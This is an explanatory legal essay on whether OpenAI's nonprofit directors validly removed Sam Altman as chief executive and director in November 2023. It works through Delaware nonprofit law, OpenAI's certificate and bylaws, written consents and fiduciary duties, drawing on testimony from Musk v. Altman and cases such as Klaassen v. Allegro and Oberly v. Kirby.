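# The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 under nonprofit fiduciary law

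## The organisation, the people and the five days

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. In November 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled it, although it also had a for-profit business that a planned share sale valued at about $86 billion. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, one of the founders, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

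Most accounts treat those five days as a struggle for power or a quarrel over how fast to build and sell AI. The events also present a hard case in charity law. The directors of a charity hold its property and powers for a stated purpose, and the law imposes duties on how they use both. It is fair to ask whether OpenAI's directors kept to those duties, both when they dismissed Altman and when they decided to take him back.

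Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accuses Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. Several of the people involved in the dismissal gave sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard some of it, either live or recorded. Few of them were neutral, and they were recalling events from at least two years earlier, but before the lawsuit the public had little beyond leaks and press statements.

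### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI, Inc. stood at the top of the structure. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes it as a Delaware nonprofit corporation and a 501(c)(3) public charity, a status named after the section of the federal tax code that exempts charities. Delaware lawyers call such a body a nonstock corporation. It has no shares, so it has no shareholders or other owners. When the project began in 2015, Altman told an interviewer, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

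In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, can vote them out, and can sue them for breaking their duties. A nonstock corporation may give those votes to people called members. Its purpose is written into its certificate, the founding document it files with the state. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's certificate as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not to serve anyone's private gain. OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI states its mission in nearly the same words as the certificate, but a company can reword a mission statement on its website when it likes, while the charitable purpose legally restricts how the nonprofit can use its property.

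OpenAI created its profit-making side in 2019. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form allowed it to raise such sums while still serving the mission. It therefore set up what it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. Investors and staff also agreed in writing that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial stake.

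By November 2023 several legal entities lay between the nonprofit and the people writing the software. According to the British competition regulator's merger decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2025), the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the capped-profit business and controlled its strategy and daily operations. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describes the economic interests. A holding company pooled those of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and it held most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority economic interest.

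Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The total of about $13 billion made it by far the biggest investor, but it had very little formal say. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, its votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor, and it could not appoint anyone to the nonprofit's board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it the right to appoint one director, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. In December 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson went further, telling Fortune (2023) that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was simply entitled to a share of profit distributions.

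Beyond its formal rights, Microsoft supplied the computing power on which OpenAI ran, and it conceded to the British regulator that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The regulator concluded that this influence was strong but fell short of control. Under the law of directors' duties, the formal position comes first, and no investor had a vote on who ran OpenAI. Microsoft's influence is relevant to why the board gave way.

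During the crisis, Confino (2023) pointed to the Charter's statement that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI's own account of its structure, which Fan and Nguyen reproduce, likewise named humanity as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary, ahead of investors. Humanity cannot sue or vote out a director, so the legal force of these statements depends on the ordinary duties that directors owe to a charitable corporation and its purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the arrangement changed in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the business became a public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control, and conventional shares replaced the capped interests.

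### Six directors and four votes

The nonprofit's board had six directors in early November 2023. Three ran the company: Altman as chief executive, Brockman as president and chairman of the board, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, as chief scientist. The other three were independent, meaning they did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Fan and Nguyen doubt that all three were independent in a fuller sense, citing outside business interests and shared ideological ties, which are matters for the law on conflicts of interest.

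Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI, which is unusual for the head of a technology company. OpenAI disclosed that he had one indirect interest, through an investment fund of Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run.

The board began 2023 with nine directors, but three left during the year and had not been replaced by November. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left in March to avoid conflicts with his investments in other companies. The other two were Shivon Zilis, also a venture capitalist, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

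The departures gave Sutskever and the three independent directors a majority. Their four votes would have been one short on a board of nine, but were just enough on a board of six. Had Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three against three. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His testimony supports both the reading that his concerns were long-standing and the reading that the timing had as much to do with the number of votes available as with anything Altman did that autumn.

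Whether a removal is lawful depends not just on a majority vote but also on Delaware's corporation statute and OpenAI's bylaws, the internal rules that rank below its certificate of incorporation.

### From the vote to the review

Accounts differ by a day on both Altman's dismissal and his return. Most date the dismissal to 17 November, when the board announced it, although the directors had acted the day before. Fan and Nguyen put his return on 22 November, while the British regulator puts it on the evening of the 21st. The announcement of his return went out at 10.03 p.m. in California, when it was already the 22nd on the east coast.

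- 16 November 2023: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner sign a document that ends Altman's employment and names Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.
- 17 November: The board announces the dismissal and removes Brockman as a director, without prior notice to Microsoft; Brockman resigns from the company the same day.
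- 18 November: News outlets report that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, is discussing Altman's return.
- 19 November: The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch; shortly before midnight Microsoft announces that it has hired Altman to lead a new research lab.
- 20 November: A large majority of employees threaten to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstates Altman and resigns, and Sutskever signs their letter.
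- 21 November: OpenAI announces an agreement in principle under which Altman returns as chief executive, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join D'Angelo on a new board.
- 29 November: The settlement takes effect, with Taylor as chairman and neither Altman nor Brockman on the board.
- March 2024: The law firm WilmerHale completes its review for the successor board, which concludes that Altman should stay; he rejoins the board along with three new independent directors.

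Taylor had chaired Twitter's board and Summers had been US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo was the only director who served both before and after the settlement.

### The statement of 17 November

The board gave its reasons in public once, in a few sentences, and nearly every later argument goes back to them. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its "ability to exercise its responsibilities" and that it had lost confidence in him as the company's leader.

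The statement did not specify what Altman had concealed or misstated, or when, and it alleged no financial wrongdoing or breach of safety rules. It also understated what happened to Brockman, saying that he would be "stepping down" as chairman and would keep his job under the new chief executive. The Competition and Markets Authority records that the board removed him as a director.

Still, the charge the board chose has a definite legal meaning. A board made up partly of outsiders depends on management for information. In a deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial, McCauley said she had believed when she joined that OpenAI's structure would help it "resist pressure from investors", but that the structure worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If she was right, a chief executive who misled the directors on any subject deprived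 them of what they needed to do their job. Whether Altman did mislead them, and whether that would be enough to justify removing him, are separate questions.

### What the directors of a charity owe

A fiduciary holds power or property on behalf of others, and a fiduciary duty is the obligation to use it for their benefit. Trustees and company directors both have such duties. At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. Lawyers usually call fidelity to the mission the duty of obedience.

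To illustrate the differences, suppose a charity runs the lifeboat in a small harbour town and its directors decide to buy a new boat.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly and to pay attention when they decide. If the lifeboat directors approve the purchase without asking whether the boat has passed a safety inspection, they breach this duty, even if the boat turns out to be sound.

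The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and not for a private interest. A director breaches this duty if he steers an order to his brother's boatyard at an above-market price, even if he has read the specifications carefully.

The duty of obedience requires directors to keep the organisation to its charitable purpose and its governing documents. If the directors sell the lifeboat and open a sailing school because it brings in more money, they breach this duty even if they studied the figures carefully and have nothing to gain personally, since the donors and the certificate dedicated the money to rescue. Lawyers disagree over whether obedience is a separate duty or part of loyalty. The answer makes little difference for most charities, but it could matter a good deal for OpenAI, where the dispute is often about whether a decision that was good for the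 business was also good for the purpose.

Schizer also said that directors oversee the people who manage a nonprofit rather than managing it themselves. One of their most important tasks, he said, is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's work, and dismissal is appropriate if they find that the chief executive is not advancing the mission. His general account of these duties is conventional. His criticisms of OpenAI call for some caution, because Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and the criticisms rested on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. According to The Mendocino Voice, OpenAI's lawyer challenged him on other grounds during cross-examination, attacking his ignorance of AI and his inability to value the company's intellectual property.

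Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company to enforce their duties. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too many or too scattered to act, with "all of humanity" an extreme case. The law therefore makes the state's attorney general responsible for protecting charitable property. If the lifeboat directors overpaid the brother's boatyard, the attorney general could investigate and ask a court to make them restore the money. OpenAI is overseen by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both took part in nearly a year of talks before the restructuring of 2025. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that someone in government has to keep watch, because the profit-making companies might otherwise put their own interests ahead of the charity's purpose, and the sums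 at stake are very large.

A judge or an attorney general who took up the events of November 2023 would have to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Did four directors have the power to remove Altman and Brockman, and did they use it validly?
2. By what legal standard does a court judge a decision of this kind?
3. Was a lack of candour a sufficient ground for dismissal?
4. Did the directors inquire enough before they acted, and were they free of conflicts of interest?
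5. Did the removal serve the charitable purpose?
6. Could the board properly reverse itself and resign under pressure?
7. What did the WilmerHale review find, and how much weight can its findings bear?
8. Who could have challenged any of these decisions, and how have the rules for removing a chief executive changed since?

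## Whether the board had the power to remove him and used it validly

Four of OpenAI's six directors very probably had the power to dismiss Altman and to remove him and Brockman from the board, and they could do so without warning either man. But they had to take the steps in the right order, and the published accounts do not show whether they did.

The rules come partly from the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs every corporation formed in that state, and partly from OpenAI's own certificate and bylaws. OpenAI had to file copies of both documents when it registered as a charity with California's attorney general, and its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes the certificate of December 2015 and the bylaws of January 2016. By November 2023 these were nearly eight years old, and there are signs that OpenAI had amended them.

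### Directors who were also members

In November 2023, Altman lost his positions as chief executive and director, and Brockman lost his board seat and the chairmanship. The rules for removing a chief executive differ from those for removing a director because different bodies choose them, although people usually speak of these events as one decision.

OpenAI's board appoints its officers, including the chief executive. Under the bylaws, they serve "at the pleasure of the Board", which may remove any of them "with or without cause". Section 142 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* leaves the terms on which officers serve almost entirely to the bylaws and the board. The directors therefore had the power to dismiss Altman without proving that he had lacked candour or giving any other reason. If he had an employment contract, the bylaws preserved his rights under it, but such rights usually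 entitle an officer to compensation rather than reinstatement.

A board has no such power to remove directors. Section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove them, with or without cause, and section 141(j) substitutes members for shareholders in a nonstock corporation. OpenAI's bylaws likewise give the members "the exclusive right to remove a director", and allow the board to do so only if the certificate permits it. The 2015 certificate does not permit it.

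OpenAI's members were its directors. Under Article II of the bylaws, everyone who joins the board becomes a member, and anyone who leaves it immediately stops being one. The same six people therefore held two sets of powers, one as directors and one as members, with different procedures for using each.

| Decision | Who takes it | At a meeting | In writing, without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | A majority of the directors present, after notice to all | Every director must sign |
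| Removing a director | The members | Four of the six members, after notice to all | Four of the six members must sign; no prior notice |

Brockman's chairmanship hardly matters here. The 2016 bylaws contain no office of chairman, and the president presides over board meetings. The board could create extra offices and remove whoever held them. If the chairman had to be a director, Brockman lost that post when he lost his board seat.

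These bylaws govern only the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., while most of the business sat in the companies beneath it. The board could also end Altman's authority in those companies, but strictly speaking it would have acted as the owner of OpenAI GP LLC, under that company's own agreement. A well-drafted resolution would have covered both the nonprofit and the companies beneath it.

### How four signatures could be enough

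The directors could have dismissed Altman at a board meeting. Any two directors could call a special meeting by giving every director 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or electronically, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to state the date, place and time, but the bylaws do not require it to state the purpose. Four of the six directors made a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present could decide. If all six had attended, the other four would have outvoted Altman and Brockman by four to two, but the two men would have had two days beforehand to find out what the meeting was for.

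A board can avoid giving advance notice of a meeting by deciding in writing, known as acting by written consent, but section 141(f) and the bylaws both require every director to sign. Four signatures on a board of six are therefore not enough. Section 141(j) lets a nonstock corporation's certificate set up a different system of management, but OpenAI's 2015 certificate did not.

The members had an easier rule, which let them act in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, if those who signed held enough votes to approve the action at a meeting that every member attended. With six members, a majority was four. Section 228 of the Delaware statute contains the same default rule and requires prompt notice of the decision to members who did not sign.

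The directors could therefore have proceeded as follows:

1. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner sign a consent as members, removing Altman and Brockman as directors. They hold four votes out of six, which is a majority.
2. They deliver the consent to the corporation. Altman and Brockman cease to be directors, and so cease to be members. The board now has four directors.
3. The same four sign a consent as the board, dismissing Altman as chief executive and appointing Murati. All four directors have signed, so the board is unanimous.

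If the four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive before removing anyone from the board, their written consent would fail because two directors had not signed it. If they removed only Altman from the board, it would still fail because Brockman, one of the five remaining directors, had not signed. This may help explain why Brockman lost his seat although the announcement accused him of nothing, but the four may have had other reasons for wanting him off the board.

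It is unclear which procedure the four used. The document of 16 November that Field describes sounds like a written consent of the board, which was invalid if Altman and Brockman were still directors when it took effect. The British regulator said that the board removed Brockman as a director. Under the 2016 bylaws only the members could do that, but an outsider could easily miss the distinction because the same people held both roles. Neither account shows whether the four also signed a consent as members.

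The dates do not settle the question either, because section 141(f) allows a person to sign a board consent that takes effect when a later event occurs, up to 60 days after signing. The signer must still be a director at that point and must not have withdrawn the consent. The four could have signed both papers on the Thursday, with the board's consent to take effect as soon as Altman and Brockman were off the board. They could even have used a single document, as long as it made clear in which capacity they were acting at each step.

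The bylaws require members to sign and date their consents and deliver them to the registered office, the principal place of business or the corporation's secretary. Members may also consent electronically, but they can send an electronic consent to the secretary or the principal office only if the board has already approved that method by resolution. If the four signed electronically and emailed their consents to the secretary without such a resolution, Altman could have argued that he was still a director.

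### A certificate that ruled out members

The sequence depends on OpenAI having members, but Article Seventh of the 2015 certificate reads, "The corporation shall not have any members." Bylaws adopted four weeks later made the directors members, but under section 109 of the statute, bylaws may not contradict the certificate.

In theory, if the single sentence in the 2015 certificate prevailed, nobody could have removed Altman or Brockman as directors, because only members had that power and there were none. The board would still have had six directors on 17 November. Four of them could not have dismissed the chief executive by written consent, so Altman would have kept that job as well.

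A court would probably not have struck down the bylaws for conflicting with the certificate's ban on members. Section 102(a)(4) of the Delaware Code provides that nonstock corporations "shall have members", and section 102(b)(1) lets a certificate regulate a corporation's affairs only in ways that are not contrary to state law. The ban forbids what the statute requires, so it is a weak basis for invalidating bylaws that comply with the statute. If the ban has no effect, the bylaws do not conflict with the certificate.

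If a court had rejected the bylaws' definition of membership, it could have relied on the statute, which treats the people entitled to vote for directors as the members when neither document states who the members are. OpenAI's bylaws gave that vote only to the serving directors, so the members would still have been the same six people, and four of them would still have been a majority.

Section 102(a)(4) also contains a savings clause, under which a corporation's failure to have members does not affect "otherwise valid corporate acts". I would be wary of resting the whole case on this clause.

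The savings clause plainly protects something like a lease or a grant, which the board can approve by itself. Removing a director requires members' votes, and the clause does not waive that requirement.

The contradiction probably arose because OpenAI's clause, which came five years after Delaware changed its law, followed an earlier practice. The law firm Proskauer explains in *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not-for-Profit Corporations* (2011) that until 2010 the state's Division of Corporations let nonstock corporations do without members if their bylaws provided for it. *New Day for Nonstock Corporations* (Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher, 2011) adds that the old statute did not seem to require members expressly and attached no consequences to lacking them. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher, Delaware lawyers who helped draft some of the legislation that changed this, describe its aims as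 codifying common sense and sparing existing corporations new burdens. Nothing in this history suggests that the legislature wanted boards whose directors nobody could remove.

OpenAI may have corrected the clause before 2023. It certainly amended the certificate at some point, because the 2015 text lacks the purpose that Not For Private Gain quotes, about artificial general intelligence benefiting all of humanity. The 2015 text refers instead to funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The bylaws seem to have changed too. The 2016 version allows at most seven directors, but OpenAI began 2023 with nine. It also makes the president the chief executive. In 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive, although those may have been their titles in the operating company.

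We cannot tell from the 2017 filing what the later documents provided about members. If the directors were still the members in November 2023, the statute's default rules allowed the same sequence of consents, unless a new certificate had restricted them. If someone else held the memberships, the four directors could not have removed Altman and Brockman from the board, and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive only at a meeting called with proper notice.

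### When secrecy undoes a decision

Following the bylaws is not always enough. Montgomery-Reeves (2021), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P.*, repeated the principle that courts ask first whether directors had legal authority to act and then whether they used it fairly. Altman and Brockman could have argued that the other four directors treated them unfairly by planning the removal without their knowledge.

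The remedy depends on whether a decision is void or only voidable. A void decision never had any legal effect, even if the people concerned went along with it. A voidable decision stands until a court sets it aside, and someone who has accepted it may lose the right to object.

*Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, a 2002 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, best supports a duty to warn. Adlerstein was a company's chief executive and controlled a majority of its votes. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, his fellow directors negotiated with an investor, Ilan Reich, without telling him. They presented their plan at a meeting on 9 July 2001 and approved it over Adlerstein's objections. The plan dismissed Adlerstein, made Reich chief executive and gave Reich control of a majority of the voting shares. The court undid the deal. If Adlerstein had known about the plan, he could have used his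 votes to remove the other directors before they acted.

The court in *Adlerstein* protected a right to stop the decision, not just a chance to lobby against it. Altman had no power to stop his removal. He and Brockman held two of the six votes, so with two days' warning they would still have lost unless they won somebody over. That was a real possibility, since Sutskever had changed sides by 20 November.

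An earlier case, *VGS v. Castiel* (2000), looks closer to OpenAI's because it involved a written consent. Two of the three managers of a limited liability company approved a merger in writing that ended the third manager's control, without telling him. The company's agreement allowed the managers to act in writing without unanimity, but the court invalidated the merger as disloyal. Here too, the third manager owned 75 per cent of the company and could have removed one of the other two if he had known. The Delaware Supreme Court later confined the decision to its facts.

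It did so in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, where the events closely resembled those at OpenAI. Eldon Klaassen was the founder and chief executive of a Dallas software company. In October 2012 the other four directors decided to replace him, held two telephone calls to prepare, and had lawyers draft the resolution. They did not warn him because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. One of them gave him a false explanation of why the company's general counsel would attend the next board meeting. At that meeting, on 1 November, they sent him out of the room, called him back, told him they were replacing him, and voted.

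Jacobs (2014), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al*, ruled against Klaassen and held that directors are not entitled to notice of a regular board meeting or, therefore, of its agenda. The planning calls did not count as board decisions. The false explanation would make the removal voidable at most, because a complaint about deception is a complaint about fairness. The court overruled earlier cases, including *Adlerstein*, to the extent that they treated unfair board decisions as void.

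*Klaassen* helps OpenAI's directors, but less than it first appears to, because it concerned a regular meeting and the 2016 bylaws require notice even of the annual meeting. If the four had treated a call with Altman on 17 November as a special board meeting, without giving Brockman 48 hours' notice, they could have broken a rule Jacobs cites, going back to 1915, that a special meeting is unlawful without due notice to all the directors. The trial judge in *Klaassen* had suggested that a decision is void when the directors break a notice requirement in the bylaws, and voidable when the lack of notice is merely unfair, but the Supreme Court declined to approve or reject that distinction. A written consent of the members avoids the problem because the bylaws require no prior notice of it.

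Deception is a more serious objection than silence. In the *Bäcker* case, Alex Bäcker had lost his job as chief executive of QLess, a queue-management software company. In November 2019 an independent director resigned, which left Bäcker and his father with two of the three occupied board seats. They needed the third director, Jeff Anderson, to attend meetings for a quorum. Bäcker gave the impression that he supported the published agenda, which included a board seat for the new chief executive, and asked for the papers in advance so that everyone could "do our homework". At the meeting he and his father dismissed the new chief executive and gave Bäcker the job.

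The Court of Chancery set the decisions aside, and the Supreme Court agreed. The trial judge remarked that the case would have been weaker if the Bäckers had plotted in secret without misleading anyone. Montgomery-Reeves put the test slightly differently, noting that a deceptive omission can be enough without an outright lie. The opinion left some of the law unsettled. As the Delaware law firm Morris James pointed out, the courts treated the decisions as void, although *Klaassen* suggests that unfairness makes a decision voidable. The courts also left open whether Anderson might have lost his right to object by staying at the meeting after he discovered the deception, because the Bäckers raised the point too late.

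Bäcker used deception to obtain a quorum. OpenAI's four directors did not need Altman or Brockman to attend or sign anything. If evidence emerged that the directors had lied to Altman that week, a court would dislike it, but he would struggle to show that the lie had caused his removal.

Altman and Brockman's best argument probably rests on a passage from another Delaware Supreme Court decision, *OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016), which Montgomery-Reeves quotes. The judges were reluctant to encourage factions on a board to develop "Pearl Harbor-like plans" against management, and wanted the whole board to deliberate with all the material information. This reasoning has some force for a charity, which has no shareholders to correct the board's mistakes afterwards. But the court did not base its decision on that remark, and a court would have to go well beyond it to impose a duty of advance notice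 that the bylaws expressly exclude. Secrecy alone should not have made the removal void or even voidable, though it may still have been careless.

### How a court would have tested the removal

Altman's obvious remedy was a lawsuit under section 225 of the Delaware statute, a fast procedure in which the Court of Chancery decides who validly holds a corporation's offices. Klaassen used it, and the court ruled on each position separately. In its October 2013 opinion in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, the trial court held that he could no longer challenge his dismissal as chief executive. He had also tried, as a shareholder, to replace directors by written consent. The court held that he had validly removed one director and elected another, but that his other changes failed.

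At OpenAI, Altman's board seat and his job as chief executive would have been harder to separate. If the members' consent was defective, Altman and Brockman were still directors, so a board consent with only four signatures was also invalid. If the directors had instead dismissed Altman as chief executive at a properly called meeting, that dismissal could have stood even if he regained his board seat.

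The court would not have decided in the same proceeding whether the directors owed anybody damages. In *Bäcker* the judge put aside the claim for breach of fiduciary duty and first decided who held the offices. Evidence of unfairness mattered at that stage only because it could invalidate the vote.

Even fast proceedings take months. The judge in *Bäcker* ruled about four months after the complaint, and Klaassen also waited four months for his trial judgment. At Altumind, three of the five directors purported to remove the other two as officers in March, and Will (2025) ruled on the dispute in October. Altman was back within five days of the announcement. If he had sued, the most important ruling would probably have been a temporary one. Courts can issue a "status quo order" that fixes who runs a company until judgment, as the Court of Chancery did for Allegro. With most of the staff threatening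 to leave, control during those months would have mattered more to either side than winning the following spring.

### Whether later conduct settled the matter

Neither Altman nor Brockman brought such a case, and their later behaviour would have made it difficult to win one. Klaassen's challenge failed because he had acquiesced. Under the test Jacobs applied, a person who knows his rights and the material facts acquiesces if he does nothing for a considerable time, freely recognises the decision, or acts in a way that is inconsistent with rejecting it later. He need not consciously intend to approve the decision. Klaassen had helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting contract and signed a document that treated the successor as chief executive. He sued seven months after his dismissal.

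Altman's conduct was at least as clear. He negotiated his return as chief executive, accepted a settlement that left him off the board, and rejoined it in March 2024 as a newly appointed director. These actions are hard to reconcile with a claim that he had been a director throughout. Brockman's conduct is slightly less clear. Fortune reported that he resigned from the company a few hours after the announcement, but resigning from his job did not mean he accepted the loss of his board seat. His return to work under a board that did not include him is better evidence that he did.

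Acquiescence can rescue a voidable decision but not a void one. If the four signed the board's consent while Altman and Brockman were still directors, and never removed them as members, the decision would be void and later acquiescence could not repair it. Section 204 of Delaware's corporation law allows a corporation to ratify an act that lacked proper authorisation, and section 205 allows the Court of Chancery to validate one. Section 114 extends both to nonprofits. Ratification under section 204 requires a formal resolution identifying the defective act, so bringing Altman back was not enough in itself. OpenAI has not announced such a resolution.

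A defect of that kind could in principle have affected the validity of the successor board's election. If Altman and Brockman never validly lost their seats, OpenAI still had six members when it elected Taylor and Summers, and a written consent electing them needed four signatures instead of three. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have needed a signature from Sutskever, Altman or Brockman.

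## The legal standard by which the decision is judged

Even if the four directors followed the correct procedure, a court could still review whether they used their power properly. A Delaware court would presume that they acted honestly and on adequate information, and it would let the dismissal stand unless someone disproved that or showed that the dismissal endangered the charity's purpose.

### Delaware's rules and California's supervision

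OpenAI operates from San Francisco, but its directors' duties were defined by the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties. Otherwise, a director's duties could depend on where someone sued.

California also has authority over OpenAI because its attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even those of a charity incorporated elsewhere. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the attorneys general of California and Delaware both approved the October 2025 restructuring with conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that lawyers for both states had argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring.

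California's standard for nonprofit directors is, on its face, somewhat stricter than Delaware's. Guidance for trustees from Cal State LA describes it as the care, "including reasonable inquiry", that an ordinarily prudent person would use in a similar position. Delaware courts normally fault directors for carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence.

California and Delaware law would treat a board that was careless but not reckless differently. Suppose directors dismiss a chief executive because of one colleague's written complaint and never speak to the two people who could confirm it. A judge applying California's standard might find that a prudent person would have asked them. A Delaware judge might agree that asking would have been wise and still uphold the decision. But California courts also defer to boards, so the difference would probably matter more in a claim against the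 directors than in an attempt to reinstate the chief executive.

### How the business judgment rule works

Delaware law distinguishes how directors should act from the test a court applies to their decisions. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* calls these the standard of conduct and the standard of review. Directors should be careful and loyal, but the standard of review is more forgiving, and by default it is the business judgment rule.

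In April 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the rule to the dismissal of a chief executive in *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*. Arthur Demoulas ran Market Basket, a supermarket chain he owned with his three sisters and a family trust. Three independent directors wanted budgets, more information about spending and a succession plan from him. He resisted, and they heard rumours from two sources that his allies were preparing a staff walkout like the one that had helped him in 2014. They suspended him in 2025 and later dismissed him. He argued that they had acted in bad faith to please his sisters.

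The court's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the corporation.
2. The challenger must disprove part of that presumption by showing that enough of the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or failed to take due care.
3. If the challenger fails, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning one logical way of pursuing the corporation's aims. An earlier judge described this as about as close to "non-review" as Delaware law comes.
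4. If the challenger succeeds, the directors must prove that what they did was entirely fair. Their own sincere belief that it was fair is not enough.

Demoulas failed at the second step. If he had succeeded, he would have won, because the directors had not tried to prove that his suspension was entirely fair.

A director has a conflict if he stands to gain personally from the decision, or depends on someone who does. Bad faith is broader. It covers a director who deliberately acts for a purpose other than the corporation's good, whether the motive is money, revenge or wounded pride, and one who knowingly ignores what his job requires. Judges infer bad faith from what people did and wrote at the time.

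Gross negligence is the usual test for a failure of care. The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had agreed to sell it after a meeting of about two hours. They relied on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive and had not seen the merger agreement. The court held that they had been grossly negligent, although nobody accused them of dishonesty.

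*Demoulas* gives boards more room to act quickly than *Van Gorkom* might suggest. Demoulas complained that the directors had relied on hearsay and should have investigated before suspending him. The judge replied that gathering information takes time and money, and that deciding how much to gather is itself a business judgment. OpenAI's 2023 board could rely on that reasoning, but the supermarket directors had given Demoulas a written list of their concerns in August 2024, and he had rebuffed them at two further board meetings before they suspended him.

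A challenger also has to discredit enough votes. Demoulas needed to prove his case against two of the three directors. At OpenAI, suppose the four directors first removed Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as a board of four, dismissed Altman as CEO. Discrediting Sutskever alone would still leave a majority of three sound votes for the dismissal, unless he had misled or dominated the others. The removal from the board is easier to challenge because it needed all four of their votes as members, out of six. A court might reasonably exclude Altman and Brockman from the count because each had a stake in keeping his own seat, but that is not certain.

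### How Delaware applies the rule to a charity

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a family dispute over a charitable foundation that a five-and-dime store magnate had set up in 1931. From 1973 his grandson Fred was its only member. In 1984 Fred secretly made his wife and four children members, and did not tell his three siblings, who were directors, until two years later. The siblings responded by passing a bylaw that made the directors the only members. Fred's family then voted as members to remove the siblings from the board and took their seats.

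The Kirby court upheld the removal. It struck down the siblings' bylaw because the foundation's certificate lawfully let existing members choose new ones. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws contain much the same rule about who the members are, but that rule contradicted a ban on members that was itself probably invalid.

Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' side and asked the court to judge the directors as trustees. Trust law almost entirely bars trustees from doing business with the trust they manage, while corporate law lets directors do business with their corporation if the terms are fair. The court applied corporate law, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation has chosen its more flexible rules. It therefore concluded that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charitable board's "facially valid decisions" any more than they would those of a company's directors.

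But the court added a limit that does not apply to ordinary companies. The people who control a charity have a special duty to further its aims and protect its property. They have no power to do anything that creates a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those aims or puts that property at risk.

The facts of *Oberly* suggest that this limit is hard to reach. Fred had concealed his choice of members and broken the certificate's rules by leaving the foundation short of members for eleven years. The court still left him in place, because he had not harmed the foundation or profited from his conduct. Under his management its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million. The siblings also asked the court to apply the stricter tests it uses in takeover battles, and it refused.

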